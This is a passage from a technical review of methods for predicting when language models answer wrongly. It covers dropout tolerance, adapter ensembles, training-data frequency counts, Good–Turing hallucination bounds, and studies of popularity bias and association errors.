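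| Model | Method | MMLU | Knowledge crosswords | HellaSwag (commonsense) | Propaganda detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Token probability | 0.608 | 0.397 | 0.599 | 0.590 |
| Mistral-7B | Other models' feedback | 0.712 | 0.761 | 0.725 | 0.625 |
| ChatGPT | Token probability | 0.715 | 0.587 | 0.599 | 0.625 |
| ChatGPT | Other models' feedback | 0.660 | 0.509 | 0.676 | 0.647 |

Feedback helped Mistral on all four tasks. The large gain on crosswords calls for some caution because only about a quarter of the answers that passed the probability threshold were right. On a task that hard, a system could get a high abstain accuracy by abstaining on nearly every question. For ChatGPT, the strongest of the three models, feedback helped on two tasks and hurt on the other two. A reviewer with less knowledge than the model it reviews can reject correct answers as easily as wrong ones.

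### Dropout tolerance

A single model can substitute for an ensemble if one disturbs it and checks whether its answer changes. Monte Carlo dropout does this at random, while Gupta, Kaur and colleagues (2025) do it systematically in *Polysemantic Dropout*. They define a layer's dropout tolerance as the smallest fraction of its neurons that one must switch off to change the model's answer. The idea is that a specialized model stores knowledge of its own field redundantly, so it can lose many neurons before its answers in that field change.

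The procedure has these steps:

1. The model answers the question normally, and the system lists the most active neurons in a chosen layer at the last token of the answer.
2. It switches off a small batch of these neurons and has the model answer again.
3. GPT-4o judges whether the new answer still means the same as the original. If it does, the system switches off another batch and repeats the test.
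4. When the meaning changes, or the list runs out, the fraction of neurons switched off gives the tolerance. A low tolerance counts as a sign of an OOD input.

Gupta and colleagues repeat this for layers 7, 15 and 22, and combine the results into a single decision with a conformal method, which limits the false-alarm rate. They tested two models built on Llama 2, one specialized in eye medicine and the other in mental health. The unfamiliar inputs were questions about COVID-19 and general medical exam questions. Combining three layers gave AUROCs 2% to 37% higher than simpler versions of the method, such as using one layer or taking a majority vote.

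The baselines did not include embedding distance or token probability, so those comparisons do not show whether dropout tolerance is better than either. The AUROCs also measure only OOD detection. Gupta and colleagues report that the mental health model tended to steer unfamiliar questions back to mental health, and that the eye model mostly made up answers to them. A detector of unfamiliar questions could have prevented many of those errors, but the experiment did not test whether a low tolerance identifies the errors that these models make within their own fields.

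### Memory and computation

Adapters eliminate almost all of the extra storage an ensemble needs. Wang and colleagues report that LLaMA-13B takes up 25 GB and one adapter 30 MB, so five full copies would need 125 GB, while one model with five adapters needs 25.15 GB. Loading an adapter onto the processor takes about 0.1 seconds, compared with 6 seconds for the full model.

An ensemble of full model copies takes a lot of storage even when the models are small. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) puts the storage for ten separate reward models based on Gemma-2B at roughly 90 GB. To save resources, it trains one reward model partway and then adds nine more output heads, so a single pass produces ten scores. The heads all use the same internal representation, so their scores can differ less than those of separate models.

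Sharing weights does not save computation in the same way. Each adapter changes the model's internal states, so the system must process the question once per adapter. For a multiple-choice question, five adapters need about five times the computation of one. For a longer answer, the system can generate the text once and then have every adapter score it. This is faster than generating five answers, because a model can score all the tokens of a finished text in parallel but has to generate them one by one. The method of Manchingal and colleagues for open-ended questions needs more computation, since it explores many possible answers and uses every adapter to judge which answers mean the same thing.

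A Laplace approximation needs only one trained adapter. Kuśmierczyk and colleagues used a version that samples predictions without running the network again, though it first has to compute how sensitive the output is to the weights. Dropout tolerance needs no extra training, but it requires a new answer and a call to GPT-4o for every batch of neurons in each of three layers.

Comparing the answers of different models is the only one of these methods available to an outsider who sees just a commercial model's text output, because adapters, Laplace approximations and dropout tolerance all require access to the model's weights or internal activity.

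## Counting how often a subject occurs in the training data

A frequency prior estimates the risk of error from how often a subject occurs in the training data. Most of the difficulty is in deciding what to count.

### Documents that mention both entities

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer. They used entity linking, in which software matches each name in a text to an entry in a database of people, places and things. The count takes three steps:

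1. The entity linker processes every document in the corpus and stores, for each entity, a list of the documents that mention it.
2. It does the same for the question and its accepted answers. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", it finds Dante Alighieri and Florence.
3. The count is the number of documents that appear on both lists.

Linking 2.1 terabytes of text took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores. The resulting counts are noisy. When Kandpal and colleagues read one counted document for each of 300 trivia questions, a third of the documents contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant.

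This count requires the right answer, which a system deciding whether to abstain does not have. The system could use the model's own answer instead, but then it could make the estimate only after the model had answered. A wrong answer can also appear in many documents with the subject, as Rome does with France. Counting only the subject requires no answer but loses information. For example, a corpus might mention a footballer in 100,000 documents but name his primary school in only two. Accuracy rose with subject counts overall, but the two were unrelated among questions whose subject and answer shared fewer than five documents.

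### Exact word sequences

Searching for exact text is much faster than linking entities. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, built an engine that counts any sequence of tokens (an n-gram), however long, in public corpora with a combined total of 5 trillion tokens. It relies on a suffix array, which is an alphabetical list of everything that follows each position in the text. The string "aabaca" has six suffixes:

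| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix | a | aabaca | abaca | aca | baca | ca |

Every occurrence of a sequence is the start of some suffix, and alphabetical order puts those suffixes next to each other. The letter "a" starts the first four suffixes, so it occurs four times, while "ac" starts only the fourth, so it occurs once. The engine therefore only needs to find the first and last match, which it can do by repeatedly halving the list. This takes about 40 steps for a trillion tokens. The array stores positions instead of suffixes, so the text and array together need 7 bytes per token. For a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, the index took about two days to build, and a count takes less than 20 milliseconds on average.

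An exact search for "Dante was born in Florence" misses paraphrases, such as a sentence that calls Florence the poet's birthplace. Searching for the name alone finds more of the relevant text, but also text about other people and things with the same name. Infini-gram can search for documents that contain several sequences, such as "Dante" and "Florence", which approximates the entity count without resolving ambiguous names.

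*LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan et al., 2025) measured how much these failures matter. It annotated English Wikipedia using hyperlinks, entity linking and coreference resolution, which works out what phrases such as "the team" refer to. In an article about the American footballer Josh Allen, this method assigns "Buffalo" to his team, the Buffalo Bills, in one sentence and to the city in another. In a test on 1,000 entities, it found more correct passages than string matching did for 66% to 80% of them, depending on the string method.

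At least 97% of the passages it retrieved were correct, compared with 84% for a search on the exact official name and 27% for a search that ignored capital letters and included nicknames. Adding aliases to catch more mentions can therefore make the count worse. Annotating 3.6 billion tokens took five days on eight high-end graphics processors. At that rate, a trillion tokens would take nearly four years.

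### Page views and substitute corpora

An operator without access to the training corpus can use a public measure of the subject's popularity instead. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2022) uses the monthly page views of the subject's Wikipedia article, which are easy to look up from the question alone.

Page views measure how often people read about a subject, but a model learns from what has been written about it. Someone who has just become famous may have millions of views and hardly appear in a corpus collected the year before. When Gottesman and colleagues compared several measures, including page views, the number of passages naming both subject and answer tracked accuracy best. This was also true for models whose training data went beyond Wikipedia.

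Another option is to count in a public corpus and assume that the undisclosed training corpus is similar. Kandpal and colleagues found some support for this assumption when they counted documents matching trivia questions in five corpora. The rank correlations between corpora ranged from 0.87 to 0.97. But these corpora all consist largely of public English text, and the comparison left out questions with no matching documents. The result is weak evidence about data that a developer has licensed privately or generated itself.

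### Turning a category count into a prior

An operator can also sort the fine-tuning data into categories, such as tax or patent questions, and count the examples in the new question's category. This count indicates how much fine-tuning the model had on questions of that kind, but it ignores everything the model learned in pretraining. It also treats all questions in a category alike, and a classifier may put the new question in the wrong category.

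To turn a count of training examples into a probability of error, the operator needs held-out questions, which are questions kept out of training whose answers someone has graded. If the model got $e$ of $n$ such questions wrong in a category, the simplest estimate of its error rate there is $e/n$. This estimate is unreliable when $n$ is small. For example, a category with no errors in two questions would get an estimated error rate of zero.

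The usual remedy is shrinkage, which pulls the estimate towards a typical value when there is little evidence. Before looking at the category's results, one describes its unknown error rate with a Beta distribution, written Beta$(a, b)$, whose mean is $a/(a+b)$. After $e$ errors in $n$ questions, the distribution becomes Beta$(a+e,\, b+n-e)$, and the estimate is its mean:

$$\hat r = \frac{a+e}{a+b+n} = \frac{a+b}{a+b+n}\cdot\frac{a}{a+b} + \frac{n}{a+b+n}\cdot\frac{e}{n}.$$

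The right-hand side is a weighted average of the starting value and the observed error rate. A Beta(1,4) prior starts at 20% and carries as much weight as five earlier questions with one error among them. Here is its effect on a small category and a large one:

| Held-out questions | Errors | Observed rate | Estimate with Beta(1,4) | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0% | 1/7, about 14% | 0.4% to 46% |
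| 200 | 20 | 10% | 21/205, about 10% | 6% to 15% |

The small category looks perfectly safe on the observed rates, but after shrinkage it looks somewhat riskier than the large one. The ranges show that two correct answers are only weak evidence that a category is safe.

The estimate for the small category is higher only because two questions barely move it from the starting value of 20%, so it does not show that the model has learned less about that category. The model may have learned less if there were few fine-tuning examples, and its true error rate may then be higher. Having few held-out questions only makes the operator less certain of that rate. Grading more answers would reduce this uncertainty but would not improve the model, whereas adding training examples may.

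The Beta(1,4) prior accounts for the lack of held-out questions but not for the lack of training examples. The operator can account for both by making the prior mean depend on the number of fine-tuning examples, for instance by checking how error rates change with that number across categories. Suppose categories with very few examples average 40% errors. A Beta(2,3) prior has that mean and the same weight as Beta(1,4), and no errors in two questions would give an estimated error rate of 2/7, or about 29%.

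### Accuracy rises with frequency

There is good evidence that models do worse on rare subjects on average. Kandpal and colleagues tested BLOOM-176B, a 2022 model with public training data, on trivia questions. It answered 25% of questions correctly when the training data contained about 10 relevant documents, and more than 55% when there were about 10,000. Other models and a second set of questions showed the same trend.

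Rare questions do not seem to be harder in themselves, since people who had the relevant text in front of them were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. To test directly whether the number of documents affects accuracy, Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters twice. Before the second run, they deleted all the documents relevant to 100 trivia questions from each frequency band, about 30% of the corpus. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had originally had many relevant documents and changed little on those with few, most of which the first model had already got wrong. The second model also trained for 30% fewer steps, which could explain a small part of the drop.

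A subject's page views are also related to accuracy, but more loosely. Mallen and colleagues built PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions covering 16 kinds of relationship, such as a film's director or a person's occupation. They tested ten models and correlated the logarithm of the subject's page views with whether the answer was right. The correlation was roughly 0.1 for the weakest models and 0.4 for the strongest, a version of GPT-3. A correlation of 0.4 corresponds to only about 16% of the variance, and it does not give the AUROC for single answers.

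On the 4,000 least popular subjects, accuracy was 15% for a model with 6 billion parameters, 16% for one with 20 billion and 19% for GPT-3. Increasing model size mostly improved accuracy on popular subjects. These models are old, so the figures are not a guide to what current models know.

The effect of popularity also depended on the kind of question. Accuracy rose clearly with popularity on questions about directors, but on questions that asked for a country it was high regardless of popularity, apparently because the models could often guess the country from the subject's name. A prior based on popularity alone would therefore overestimate the risk of error for an obscure village with a plainly Polish name.

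Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Dawn After the Dark*, found that factual accuracy changed in steps, rather than smoothly, with how often an entity occurs. They divided the 5,000 Wikipedia titles that occur most often in Wikipedia's text into ten groups by frequency, then asked ChatGPT and a small Llama 2 model to introduce about 100 entities from each group. GPT-4 extracted the factual statements from each response and judged whether they were true.

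Hallucination rates fell across three levels as entity frequency increased. The lowest rate was for the most frequent tenth of entities, which accounted for over 85% of all occurrences. Each group is small, so the steps between levels may not be natural thresholds. Every entity in the study was among the most common in Wikipedia, so the results do not cover truly rare subjects.

### What newer corpus studies add

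Because Gottesman and colleagues trained their own models on the annotated Wikipedia text, they knew exactly which entities each model had been trained on and when. Their largest model, with 1 billion parameters, correctly answered 7.4% of all PopQA questions, but 66% of those whose subject and answer often appeared together in the text. Increasing the size from 170 million to 1 billion parameters helped with pairs that appeared together in at least 100 passages, but made little difference for rarer pairs.

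Frequency did not fully determine which facts the model knew. Gottesman and colleagues checked the model every 20,000 training steps and found that it also forgot facts. Among pairs that shared over 1,000 passages, it lost 5.2% of the facts between checks, while it learned 8% of those with 1 to 10 shared passages. Wording may explain some of this. For frequent pairs, the facts the model got right tended to come from text that named both entities instead of using a pronoun or a description. A raw count weights every mention equally, but a model may learn less from "he was born there" than from a sentence with both names.

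A high count can also cause errors. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. The training corpus of the open OLMo-2 models mentions France 211.5 million times and Brazil 67.3 million times, so a model that chose the name mentioned more often would wrongly choose France.

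One experiment tested what best predicted a model's choices at each stage of training: which entity it had seen more often, which came first or last in the question, or which was the right answer. Small models, given enough example comparisons, first chose the more frequent entity, then chose by position, and finally learned to compare the values. When every country appeared about equally often in the training text, the frequency stage almost disappeared, so the uneven counts caused it.

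OLMo-2 models with up to 32 billion parameters went through the stages in the same order, though some never reached the last. At the first public checkpoint of the largest model, frequency was the best predictor in 15 of 18 versions of the task. These included eight of the nine that asked for the smaller value, where the more frequent entity is usually the wrong choice. In the small models, the bias faded but never vanished, and accuracy remained higher when the right answer was the more frequent of the two. Chan and colleagues therefore give a reason to look at the competing answers as well as the subject, because a question about France would appear very safe if only the subject were counted.

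### The Good–Turing estimate

Statistical theory offers another reason to expect errors on rare facts. Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays. Of these, 200 are about people who appear only once, and the other 800 are about 100 people who appear eight times each. The Good–Turing estimate, which goes back to Alan Turing, gives the chance that the next statement from the same source will be about someone new:

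$$\hat M = \frac{N_1}{N} = \frac{200}{1000} = 20\%,$$

where $N$ is the number of statements and $N_1$ is the number of facts that appear exactly once. To see why this works, remove one statement at random and treat it as the next one to arrive. Its subject will be missing from the remaining 999 exactly when that person appeared only once, and the chance of this is 20%.

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, connected this estimate to false statements. They call a model calibrated if, on average, the statements it generates with a given probability occur in real text with that same probability. About 20% of new birthday statements concern people absent from the corpus, so a calibrated model must give roughly that much probability to statements that are not in its training data. The training data doesn't contain those people's birthdays, and a guess is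 right only one time in 365, so nearly all of that 20% is false.

In the exact result, let $\rho$ be the largest possible ratio of true to false statements and Mis the degree of miscalibration, from 0 to 1. With probability at least $1-\epsilon$,

$$\text{error rate} \ge \frac{N_1}{N} - \text{Mis} - \frac{3\rho}{\epsilon} - \sqrt{\frac{6\ln(6/\epsilon)}{N}} .$$

The proof makes several assumptions:

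- The training documents are independent draws from a fixed source, with at most one fact in each.
- Everything in them is true.
- False statements vastly outnumber true ones.
- Given the training data, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, and none is expected to occur more often than another.

The model also generates text without a prompt. The facts must be arbitrary, like birthdays, which a model cannot work out from a rule as it could a sum.

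The bound is informative only when falsehoods vastly outnumber facts. Even 364 wrong dates for each correct birthday are too few. At 99% confidence, the third term is $3/(364 \times 0.01) = 0.82$, which makes the right-hand side negative, and the bound uninformative, for a corpus in which 20% of facts appear only once.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proved a version that handles this case and also allows for prompts and for the answer "I don't know". They assume that each prompt has one right answer, drawn at random from a set of possible answers and independently of every other prompt. The singleton rate $\text{sr}$ is the number of prompts that the training data answers exactly once, divided by the number of training examples $N$. If every prompt has at least $k$ possible wrong answers, then with probability at least 99%,

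$$\text{error rate} \ge \text{sr} - \frac{2}{k} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt N} - \text{Mis},$$

where Mis is now measured at a single probability threshold. Take 100 million training examples, a singleton rate of 20%, 364 wrong dates per person and a miscalibration of 0.01. The bound is

$$0.20 - 0.005 - 0.015 - 0.01 = 0.17,$$

so the model answers at least 17% of birthday prompts wrongly. With only 1 million examples, the third term grows to 0.118 and the bound falls to about 7%. Kalai and colleagues also show that some calibrated model achieves an error rate of about 20% in the larger case, so the bound is nearly as high as it could be.

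The bound applies to base models, which are trained only to predict text and tend to be well calibrated. A system that answers from a fixed database and otherwise says "I don't know" makes no errors, but it is badly calibrated as a model of the training text. A system can therefore avoid the bound by abstaining.

### Tests and revisions of the bound

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, varied the share of once-seen facts in sets of 10,000 film facts. They trained simple models on these sets to choose each item in a fact from the one before it. As the share rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. Miscalibration also rose, which is consistent with errors growing more slowly than the share of once-seen facts. Miao and Kearns advise using the bound as a guide, not an equation. They also repeated as little as 5% of the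 training examples to make their models less calibrated, which cut hallucination by up to 40%.

One version of the original result did not require unseen facts to be equally frequent, but its error term grew with the size of the corpus, which left open the possibility that enough data would eliminate hallucination. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, removed the dependence on corpus size. They show that the deciding factor is how much probability a model gives to statements outside its training data. If that probability is substantial, more data alone will not eliminate errors, even if the model is poorly calibrated.

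Das and Srivastava keep the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) reject it for science in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*. Chemistry makes some untested formulas more plausible than others, so a model can produce new statements that are true. When they trained models on materials and genomics data, increasing the share of facts that appeared only once led to more correct discoveries. A model is therefore likely to answer a question outside its training data incorrectly when the answer is arbitrary, but less likely to do so when it can reason its way to the answer.

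### An average over facts

The singleton rate is one number for a whole collection of facts, so it cannot rank two questions or identify a wrong answer. It can differ between types of fact, and Kalai and Vempala extend their bound to each type separately. They suggest that perhaps half of social media posts about what someone had for lunch describe a fact that appears nowhere else. References to published articles usually appear many times. An operator could use such rates to give some categories a higher starting risk, but every question within a category would get the same value.

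The facts seen once serve only to estimate how many facts are missing from the corpus, and the model does not necessarily get them wrong. In the birthday example, a model could remember all 200 once-seen birthdays and still meet the bound, because its errors would be about people who are not in the corpus.

Real models make many errors that are not inevitable under this theory. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate about facts that appear more than once, yet BLOOM-176B missed more than a third of the trivia questions that had about 10,000 relevant training documents. Limited capacity and imperfect training may explain such errors, but the share of facts seen only once does not predict them.

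## Whether rarity predicts the individual error

The accuracy curves for rare and common subjects are averages over many questions, but a system that abstains has to decide whether to give each answer individually. The number of times a subject appears in the training data can track average accuracy closely and still be a poor way to rank individual answers by how likely they are to be correct.

### Counts as an error score

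Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, tested training-data counts on two RedPajama-INCITE models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, whose training text is public. They counted exact token sequences in the 1.3-trillion-token training corpus. The models answered TriviaQA and NQ-Open questions from memory. For CoQA, the models also had a passage, and most answers were short extracts from it.

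For each question, Zhang and colleagues averaged the training-data counts of its sequences of one to five tokens. They also averaged the counts of key phrases that GPT-4o picked out. On TriviaQA and NQ-Open, the question counts predicted errors with an AUROC of only about 0.6. On CoQA, they had no measurable predictive value, probably because the passage supplies the facts whether or not the training text did. The average log-probability of the answer predicted errors better than the counts on all three datasets.

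The counts themselves explain part of the weakness. One question asks who wrote the Communist Manifesto, "published on Feb 21, 1848". In the corpus, "21, 1848" occurs about 4,600 times and "Manifesto" about 1.6 million times, so an average of the two depends almost entirely on "Manifesto". By contrast, about 41% of the key phrases from TriviaQA and 55% of those from NQ-Open never occur in the corpus word for word. These phrases, such as "completion of tower of london", all get a count of zero, however well the corpus covers their subjects.

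The counts carry some information. On TriviaQA, the average of a score computed from three-token sequences differed significantly between right and wrong answers ($p = 0.00003$). But the two distributions overlapped heavily, and a large sample can make even a tiny difference significant. If two bell curves of equal width had means a tenth of a standard deviation apart, a t-test on 3,500 answers of each kind would give a t-statistic of about 4.2, the same size as Zhang and colleagues found, but the AUROC would be only 0.53.

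### Why a steep curve can rank answers poorly

Better counts would not remove the problem, as an example with two frequency groups shows. Suppose a system receives 100 questions about rare subjects and 100 about common ones, and answers 25% and 55% of them correctly, roughly as BLOOM-176B did in the tests of Kandpal and colleagues:

| | Rare subjects | Common subjects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 75 | 45 | 120 |
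| Right answers | 25 | 55 | 80 |

Accuracy more than doubles from the rare group to the common one. A score that labels each question "rare" or "common" places 75/120 of the wrong answers in the suspect group, along with 25/80 of the right ones. Its AUROC is therefore

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{75}{120} - \tfrac{25}{80}\right) = 0.66 .$$

If the system abstains on all the rare subjects, its risk falls from 60% to 45%. It withholds 25 right answers and still gives 45 wrong ones.

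The result also depends on the mix of questions. If only 10% of them concern rare subjects and the error rates stay the same, the AUROC falls to 0.55, because most errors now occur on common subjects. Two equal groups would give an AUROC of 0.9 if, for instance, the model got 90% of the rare questions wrong and 10% of the common ones. The curves in the long-tail studies are steep, but much less steep than this.

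### Counting the answer as well

Once the model has answered, a system can also count how often that answer appears in the training data. Zhang and colleagues found that these counts typically gave an S-shaped ROC curve (the AUROC is the area under this curve). Very frequent answers were often wrong, which they attribute to memorized or templated text. For example, the larger model sometimes answered an NQ-Open question by repeating the marker that introduces each question in the prompt. Below a certain frequency, answers tended to be the names of real people, places and things, and the more frequent of these were more often right.

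No single frequency cut-off works well if the error rate rises with frequency over part of the range and falls over another. Suppose a model gives 100 rare, 100 moderately common and 100 very common answers, with error rates of 60%, 30% and 60%. Ranking the answers by frequency gives an AUROC of 0.5, because the high error rates at the two ends offset each other. Yet releasing only the middle group would reduce the error rate among released answers from 50% to 30%.

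CoQA was an exception. The frequency of the whole answer was strongly related to whether it was right when Zhang and colleagues required an exact match with a reference answer, but noticeably less so when they graded by word overlap. Strict grading may have produced part of the stronger relationship, since a longer wording is both rarer in the corpus and less likely to match a reference exactly.

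In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) got much better results by counting how often the subject and the answer appear together. They asked six models, including ChatGPT and open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, who directed a film, who performed a song and where a basketball player was born. They had no access to the training data, so they measured an entity's popularity by how many language editions of Wikipedia cover it. For the joint count, they used the number of Wikipedia articles that mention both the subject and the model's answer.

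The table shows the percentage of answers that each measure correctly classified as right or wrong, averaged over the models. Each measure was used alone, with a threshold chosen on separate data. A rule that gave every answer the same label would score between 50% and 75%, depending on the model and dataset.

| Measure | Film directors | Song performers | Players' birthplaces |
|---|---|---|---|
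| Token probability of the answer | 81.9 | 80.7 | 68.7 |
| Popularity of the subject | 70.3 | 68.3 | 55.0 |
| Popularity of the answer | 67.7 | 63.2 | 61.4 |
| Articles mentioning both | 87.6 | 87.3 | 62.0 |

On films and songs, the joint count outperformed the model's own probability. A film and the director Llama 3 8B named for it typically appeared together in 11 Wikipedia articles when the answer was right and in none when it was wrong. The joint count therefore works more as a crude fact check against Wikipedia than as a measure of rarity, and it can work only if Wikipedia contains the fact. Subject popularity, the only one of these measures available before the model answers, did much worse than token probability on all three sets.

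### Popular wrong answers

Frequency may also cause errors by making a model more likely to give a popular wrong answer than an obscure right one. When the open models in Ni and colleagues' tests were wrong, their answer was more popular than the right one in 48% to 64% of cases for films, 44% to 60% for songs and 69% to 79% for birthplaces.

The figures for films and songs are weak evidence of a bias towards popular names. If wrong answers came at random from the same pool as right ones, about half would be more popular than the right answer. ChatGPT's errors on films went the other way, with the median wrong director having articles in 5 languages and the right one in 21. The bias is clear only for birthplaces, where ChatGPT's median wrong city had articles in 186 languages and the right one in 75. But a large city is a sensible guess when a player's birthplace is unknown, because more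 people are born in large cities.

The findings on confidence matter more for abstention. The models gave their wrong answers an average token probability of 0.77. Among wrong answers about films and songs, confidence tended to be higher when more articles mentioned both the subject and the answer. With the popularity of each held constant, the rank correlation was between 0.14 and 0.46 for the open models. For ChatGPT, it was 0.50 on one set and 0.66 on the other. The correlation did not weaken as the Qwen2.5 models grew from 7 to 32 billion parameters. It was close to zero for birthplaces, where players and cities seldom appear in the same article.

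A model that names a film's producer as its director could therefore be confidently wrong even when the joint count is high. The evidence is correlational, as Ni and colleagues acknowledge, and Wikipedia statistics may not match the models' training data.

### A multiple-choice test that forces its result

In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models on multiple-choice questions and measured each option's popularity by its Wikipedia page views. The models were right 45% of the time when they chose an option of low popularity, but only 3% of the time when they chose a highly popular one. Their average confidence nevertheless stayed between 0.54 and 0.59.

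Abdallah and colleagues built the questions in a way that nearly guarantees this collapse. In the set they call Popular Trap, all three wrong options are more popular than the right one. They also rescaled popularity within each question so that the top option scores 1, and counted anything above 0.7 as highly popular. The right answer can therefore be highly popular only when it is almost as popular as the top wrong option. Even a model that chose at random would nearly always be wrong when it picked a highly popular option. In a more detailed breakdown of this set, accuracy is 0.46 for options of low popularity, 0.57 for medium and 0.04 for high, so it falls only in the band that almost no right answers can reach.

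Overall accuracy is a fairer test. If popular wrong options drew the models away from the right answer, accuracy should fall in Popular Trap and rise when the right answer is the most popular option. Averaged over all models and datasets, accuracy was 42.5% with randomly chosen wrong options, 43.8% in Popular Trap and 43.3% when the right answer was meant to be the most popular.

The design could hide a real effect in two ways. Abdallah and colleagues suggest that famous wrong options may be easier to rule out because they fit the question less well. The researchers also reused the random wrong options when they could not find enough unpopular ones for a question, which weakens the comparison with the third set.

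They also point out that the same model correctly answered 29% of the questions it got wrong in Popular Trap when the right answer was the most popular option, so it did not simply lack the knowledge. But switching to random wrong options corrected almost as many errors (13.8% of all questions, compared with 14.8%). Most of these corrections may therefore come from replacing the options, whatever their popularity.

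The evidence of a real effect is better for some commercial models. On one set of 874 questions, Popular Trap lowered accuracy from 65.1% to 58.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 62.8% to 55.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 70.1% to 64.5% for o1-mini, a reasoning model. The questions stayed the same and only the wrong options changed, so the choice of wrong options caused the drop. However, the options may have differed in more than popularity.

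In another test, the choices were one famous name, two obscure names and "None of the above", which was correct. Models chose the correct option only 11% of the time. They chose the famous name 34% of the time and the obscure names the other 55%, or about 27% each, so they favored the famous name only mildly.

### The same fact in two directions

A model's answer may depend on which of two entities the question names first, but a count of how often they appear together does not. In an example from *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (He, He and colleagues, 2025), OLMo2-13B accepted that the footballer Diego Maradona has a sibling named Raul, but not that Raul, his lesser-known brother, has a sibling named Diego.

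He et al. studied four relationships that hold in both directions: siblings, spouses, twin towns and places that share a border. They counted names in Dolma, a public training corpus for the OLMo models, and paired entities that occur at least 100,000 times with rarer ones. Models had to confirm each fact in both directions, as a question and as a statement. Because an entity can have several names, the test used up to 36 wordings per fact, and one correct response was enough.

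The models recognized more facts when the frequent entity came first than when the rare one did. When both entities were frequent, the order made no significant difference. A frequency prior based on the pair would miss this effect, but one based on the first entity would at least predict which order leads to more recognized facts.

Reversing a statement is an experiment on word order, so the order caused the change in response. The evidence on frequency is still correlational, because He and colleagues did not change how often the models had seen any name. The measure also counts every "yes" to a true statement as recognition, so the results would look the same if a famous name in first position simply made a model more willing to say yes.

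### Errors on facts the model knows

Some errors occur even though the model has learned all the facts it needs. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that a frequent association can override a fact that settles the question. They describe a prompt about a physicist who made major contributions to modern physics but did not formulate special relativity. A model asked to choose between Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein may pick Einstein because "special relativity" is so strongly linked to him.

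Their theory treats an answer as a competition between two associations, each linking a cue in the prompt to a task or relation that the cue brings to mind. Let $f_{\text{wrong}}$ and $f_{\text{right}}$ be how often the two associations occur in pretraining, and $c_{\text{wrong}}$ and $c_{\text{right}}$ the probability that each one, if the model follows it, leads to its answer. The odds of the wrong answer are then approximately at least

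$$\frac{f_{\text{wrong}}}{f_{\text{right}}} \times \frac{c_{\text{wrong}}}{c_{\text{right}}} .$$

If both associations lead to their answers equally reliably and the wrong one is three times as frequent, the wrong answer is about three times as likely as the right one. The formula makes the strong assumption that the rest of the prompt, including the decisive fact, does not change the odds between the two associations. A more general version lets the prompt shift the odds within a limit.

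To test the idea, Hu and colleagues wrote 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each description fits both people except for one fact that rules out one of them. They also asked about the relevant facts separately. The table shows results for models with a low reasoning setting, or without reasoning in the case of DeepSeek:

| Model | Error rate | Error rate when both facts were known | Error rate, wrong scientist more famous |
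|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | 19.0% | 17.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37.2% | 34.5% | 34.7% |

Across all four model families and both reasoning settings, 36% to 80% of errors were on questions where the model had answered both factual questions correctly. When the prompt included full profiles of both scientists, six of the eight configurations made no errors, and the worst had an error rate of 3.4%. The models could compare the facts when the prompt supplied them, but did not always recall and apply them otherwise.

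A simple preference for famous names cannot explain these errors. In every configuration, models made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous of the two, as measured by page views, article length and links. For Claude, the error rate was 17.4% in those cases and 34.2% in the others. Models may learn more about famous people in training, which would make a mismatched description easier to detect. Hu and colleagues conclude that the errors come from specific associations, such as those between a person and an award or institution. They did not measure how often any association occurred in the models' training data, so their results are consistent with the frequency theory but do not test it directly.

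The errors were also hard to detect from variation among sampled answers. With Llama 3.1 8B, semantic entropy had an AUROC of only 0.528 on these questions. A model can repeat the same wrong answer across samples if it follows the same association each time.

Models can fail this way even on common subjects, where word frequency would not flag the question as risky. Hu and colleagues also describe asking models whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many recommend walking, although the car has to be there. In 500 everyday problems of this type, error rates ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek.

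### An experiment on exposure

Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, tested the role of frequency by changing models' training data. They invented 50 pairs of people and continued training three 3-billion-parameter models on sentences about them. Each person appeared in 40 sentences. In the balanced condition, two sentences linked a person to each of two institutions. In the most unequal condition, 28 sentences linked the person to one institution and two linked them to the other, and the imbalance was reversed for the other person in the pair.

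The test questions included short biographies of both people and asked which one fitted a description. Both biographies mentioned the institution named in the question, so it could not help identify the right person. A separate fact did that. Tong and colleagues compared the models' preference for the wrong person when the question named the institution linked more often to that person, and when it named the one linked more often to the right person. The table gives the difference, measured in log-probability per token and averaged over three training runs:

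| Model | Equal exposure | 28 sentences against 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.028 | 0.232 |
| Llama 3.2 | 0.002 | 0.064 |
| Ministral 3 | 0.013 | 0.564 |

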